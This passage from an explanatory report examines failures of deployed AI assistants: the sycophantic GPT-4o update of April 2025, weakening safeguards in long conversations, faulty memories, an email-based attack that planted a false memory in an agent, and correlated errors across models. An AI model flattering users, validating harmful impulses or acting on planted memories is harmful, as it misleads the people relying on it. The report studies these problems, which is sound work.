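where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 requires about 174 people per group, and an effect of 0.1, the size of the change in loneliness in the deactivation trial, requires about 1,570. Measuring the same people repeatedly reduces these numbers, while dropouts increase them. Looking for effects on a small minority of vulnerable users would take many more.

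## Incidents, shared faults and safety testing in released systems

Released assistants reach far more people than any trial, so effects too rare or gradual for a trial to detect may first appear in everyday use. The record of such incidents is uneven because it is mostly what companies choose to disclose and what users tell journalists. It can show that a failure happens outside the laboratory, but it rarely shows how often the failure happens.

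### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's general instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

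OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

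In an invented example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid reply gets 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. At 40%, the candid reply gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery.

The update also included changes to memory. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Later experiments with stored notes and profiles found large increases in sycophancy in several models, but not all.

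OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up ratings. Training had just rewarded the model for earning those ratings, so it was likely to score well whether or not its answers had improved.

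After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial looked good.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. The model might correctly refer a person to a crisis line when they first mentioned suicide, but many messages later it might give an answer that broke its safety rules. OpenAI wrote that the model's safety training "may degrade". The weights don't change during a conversation, so the training's effect on the answer must weaken as the context grows. Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, in which many examples overcame expectations from pretraining,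 suggest one way this could happen, but OpenAI did not identify the cause.

OpenAI had already added reminders to take breaks during long sessions when it announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. In October 2025 it published test results for an updated GPT-5 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The first two columns of figures below show how often answers met OpenAI's standards in automated tests on difficult conversations. The last column shows how many fewer undesired answers clinicians found with the updated GPT-5 than with GPT-4o.

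| Subject | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 | Reduction from GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them and ran the tests, so the automated scores are not independent evidence. The clinicians' judgments are a useful check, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Both kinds of test used conversations that were likely to cause failures, so neither measures the error rate in ordinary use.

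For long conversations, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult cases. It didn't specify whether this figure applies to single answers or whole conversations. If each answer has a 95% chance of being safe and failures are independent, the chance that 20 answers are all safe is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Even rare failures can affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In February 2026, it reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rate was unchanged, about 1.35 million people were having such conversations each week.

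A warning sign that appears in one chat can also be missing from the next. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A specially trained model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, separately from ordinary memory.

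These notes are meant to do the opposite of the camping note, which made a dangerous request about fire seem innocent. If a user has threatened a neighbour in one chat and asks about the neighbour's daily routine in another, a note about the threat makes the second request more suspicious. In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a relative improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

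The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake, such as a false note about violent intentions, might lead the model to refuse a harmless request. OpenAI reports that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the summaries, but it doesn't say whether users can read or correct them.

Some people have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on mental health. OpenAI reported in a February 2026 post that a court had brought together several of these cases in one California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. It asked the public to reserve judgment while the facts emerged. The claims are allegations unless a court rules on them, and the number of lawsuits doesn't measure how often ChatGPT causes harm.

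### Outdated and misattributed memories

Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, wanted a chatbot to leave his wife out of a travel plan, so he told it that they had separated. According to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, the chatbot then brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule and when he complained about a bad day at work. PersistBench measures this kind of fault, which it calls cross-domain leakage. Del Rosario now uses separate chatbots for separate parts of his life, but he still values the memory when it reminds him that his children need car seats.

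Other notes are wrong from the start or become wrong later. The French technology site Clubic reports that Andrew Grush, a journalist at Android Authority, once tried an imaginary stock-market simulation with ChatGPT. Six months later, the chatbot was still citing it as real in unrelated conversations. The note may have recorded his words correctly but left out that he was pretending.

Google described several such faults when it launched Personal Intelligence. Venkatachary reports that Google's tests found the model attributing one person's interests to another, though the example of the father at the golf course is hypothetical. For instance, a receipt for heavy metal tickets might lead the model to suggest concerts to a user who bought the tickets for his brother. The model can also recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned, or an anniversary dinner with a former partner. In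 each case the email or photo is genuine, but the model infers the wrong thing from it.

Correcting the model does not always help. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who mentions that he doesn't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Hindustan Times reports that Google has since added a way to block particular information from coming up again.

These accounts probably miss the errors that are hardest to notice. A user can easily spot an unwanted remark about his divorce, but if the assistant steers him towards better-paid jobs because he once mentioned worrying about money, he may have no reason to suspect that a note influenced the advice. In a poll of Android Authority's readers that Clubic cites, 24% had cleaned up their assistant's memory and seen better answers, 14% had done so without noticing a difference, and 54% saw no need. The readers chose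 whether to take part and judged the answers themselves, so the poll is weak evidence about how common bad memories are.

An attacker can also plant a false memory in an agent that has access to a user's inbox. Clubic describes research by Yechao Zhang and colleagues in which a single email did this, and the agent's visible reply gave no sign of the change. The team behind OpenClaw, the main agent tested, disputed the test set-up and pointed out that OpenClaw's documentation recommends handling untrusted messages with a separate reader that has no memory tools.

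### When several systems fail together

A fault in a foundation model can affect every product that uses it, whereas a wrong note affects only one user. Steinhardt argued in 2021 that such shared faults would be especially dangerous if new abilities appeared suddenly. He estimated that a new ability takes between six months and five years to go from first signs to widespread use, while institutions often take years or decades to respond. He expected models to learn to hack computers, for example, and to deceive people more as developers trained them on human ratings.

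The GPT-4o update is a mild example of the second concern, since training on users' approval contributed to answers that were more pleasing but less candid. It is weaker evidence for his warning that a shared base is hard to change, because OpenAI restored the old version in about a day. However, the fault came from recent post-training, and a better version was ready to use. A fault in the pretraining data might be present in every earlier version, so restoring one might not fix it.

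Shared faults matter most when a person relies on several systems to check one another. Suppose a woman asks three medical assistants the same question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. Now suppose a shared fault makes them all fail on 5% of questions, and each also fails independently on about 5.3% of the rest. Each is still wrong 10% of the time, but all three are wrong in about 5% of cases. When the first assistant is wrong, the chance that the other two are also wrong rises from 1% to about 50%.

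*Picking on the Same Person* proposes a measure of this effect, called outcome homogenisation:

H = observed share of people whom every system fails / (failure rate of system 1 × failure rate of system 2 × …)

If failures were independent, H would be 1 on average. In the example, it is about 50. H separates shared failure from poor accuracy, because two groups of systems with the same individual error rates can have very different values.

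In the paper's experiments on credit and census data, models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different examples from the same source. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch shared more failures than models built on CLIP, which the researchers had not expected. They suspect that CLIP's broader training kept the models built on it from picking up the peculiarities of the small photo collection.

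Leaving CLIP's weights unchanged and training only a classifier on its features led to more shared failures than fine-tuning the whole model. Personalisation through context also leaves the weights unchanged, so it might preserve more of the base model's shared faults than fine-tuning would, but the experiments didn't test prompts or notes. In the language tests, a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged produced about as much homogenisation as full fine-tuning, so the number of shared weights is a poor guide to how often systems fail together.

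### Errors across companies

Using models from several companies reduces the risk less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. In a second comparison, using a leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten possible answers per question, the models matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models from different companies.

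Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met would share some mistakes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of excess agreement depends on what researchers count as independence and on which models and questions they include.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with 20 models ranking real CVs for real job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so part of this exclusion could be justified.

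The effect on applicants was different when each employer had one vacancy and made offers until it was filled. If all employers used the same model, the applicants they hired were more likely to get a job they preferred, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Shared errors can still lead every employer to reject some of the other applicants. Employers did worse, since they were less likely to hire the applicants whom people had rated highest. Kleinberg and Raghavan had predicted such a loss in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), even without a sudden change that makes the shared algorithm fail.

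Correlation also reduces the value of asking for more opinions. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the correlations between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were between 0.74 and 0.82. This makes three companies' models sound almost interchangeable, but the errors are differences between forecasts and actual outcomes. If three careful people each give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, they all have the same error, even if 60% was the best possible estimate. A comparison with human forecasters would show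 how much of the correlation is peculiar to the models.

### Similar answers to open questions

A shared tendency can matter even when no answer is wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. Different models' answers to the same request had an average vector similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where the maximum is 1. When asked for a metaphor about time, many models from many companies compared it to a river.

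Randomly paired answers, used as a baseline, had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style.

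Some of the effect remained. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the claim that the metaphors about time formed two main groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. In their own sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers mentioned a river, while many other comparisons each appeared much less often. This still suggests limited variety.

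Neither study measured how much people's answers to the same requests would vary. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Together, these results make some homogeneity likely, but the figure of 0.71 to 0.82 exaggerates it.

Schaeffer and colleagues made the answers more varied by changing the prompt, without retraining any model. A user's notes also change the prompt, so personalisation might make the answers different people get less alike. It could also make one person's answers more repetitive, as when Gemini plans a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them.

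### Repairing a shared base

The main argument for a shared base is that one repair can reach everyone who uses it. Bommasani and Liang point out that developers can concentrate their work on robustness and bias in a few models instead of repeating it for every application. For example, when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, a fault that had reached users within two days disappeared from the service about a day after the rollback began. If thousands of companies had trained separate models with the same fault, each would have had to find and fix it.

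However, a bad change spreads just as quickly. OpenAI meant the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o as an improvement, and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A repair reaches only the systems that receive the new weights or instructions, so a company that runs its own copy of a model may keep the old version for years.

Personalisation also limits what a company can fix by restoring a model's old weights. Suppose a sycophantic model tells a user that her plan to invest all her savings in a friend's restaurant is excellent, and writes in its notes that she has "a sound investment plan". Restoring the old weights would not remove that note. The repaired model would read it in the next chat, and Mao and colleagues' experiments suggest it could still affect the advice. If she exports her notes to a second assistant, she copies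 the error to a system with a different base model. A company that repairs a model may therefore need to check the notes that the faulty version wrote.

### What companies test before release

In spring 2025, OpenAI's pre-release checks included automated tests of ability and chat, sessions with expert testers, safety tests and a trial with a small group of users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health. A model that gradually came to agree with an ordinary user's bad idea could have passed all of them.

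OpenAI's later tests covered more of this risk. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. By February 2026 it was using long simulated conversations about mental health, and by May it had tested risks that become clear only across several chats. These tests do examine context, but they focus on people in acute distress. None of OpenAI's posts on this work compares a model's answers with and without the ordinary memories of a user who isn't in a crisis. For Gemini, Venkatachary lists known faults and mentions internal testing but gives no failure rates.

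A developer could at least test a sample of users' notes. Suppose a certain kind of history causes a serious failure, and one user in 1,000 has such a history. The chance of including at least one in a random sample of n histories is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

A fault triggered by one in 1,000 user histories would affect 900,000 people in a system with 900 million users. A test with ten invented profiles would almost certainly miss it. Testers need about 3,000 histories for a 95% chance of including one that triggers the fault, which is feasible with automated tests. Even then, they can miss the fault if they don't measure the failure it causes, as happened with sycophancy in 2025.

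Automated tests have a further weakness when a language model grades the answers. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A judge that is too easily swayed by a user's beliefs might likewise approve another model's sycophantic answer. Developers therefore need people to check a sample of the grades, preferably including cases where the judge and the tested model agree.

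The tests also need repeating because released systems change. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and a change to the memory system can alter answers even when the model stays the same.

### Legal duties after release

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties continue after a model is on the market. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death and serious harm to a person's health. A flattering answer or an outdated note would not normally qualify unless it led to such harm, so many faults that users describe could go unreported.

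Laws about particular uses can also miss failures that several systems share. New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have done little to study correlations between different employers' tools. An audit of one employer's tool can't show whether other employers' tools reject the same applicants.

In the United States, the Electronic Privacy Information Center has drafted legislation on chatbot safety for teenagers that would wipe a chatbot's memory between sessions. Hindustan Times reports that the aim is to stop chatbots from building on a harmful state of mind over time. The rule would prevent an old note about despair from affecting every later answer. But if it also covered safety summaries, a chatbot would have no record that a teenager had mentioned suicide in an earlier chat.
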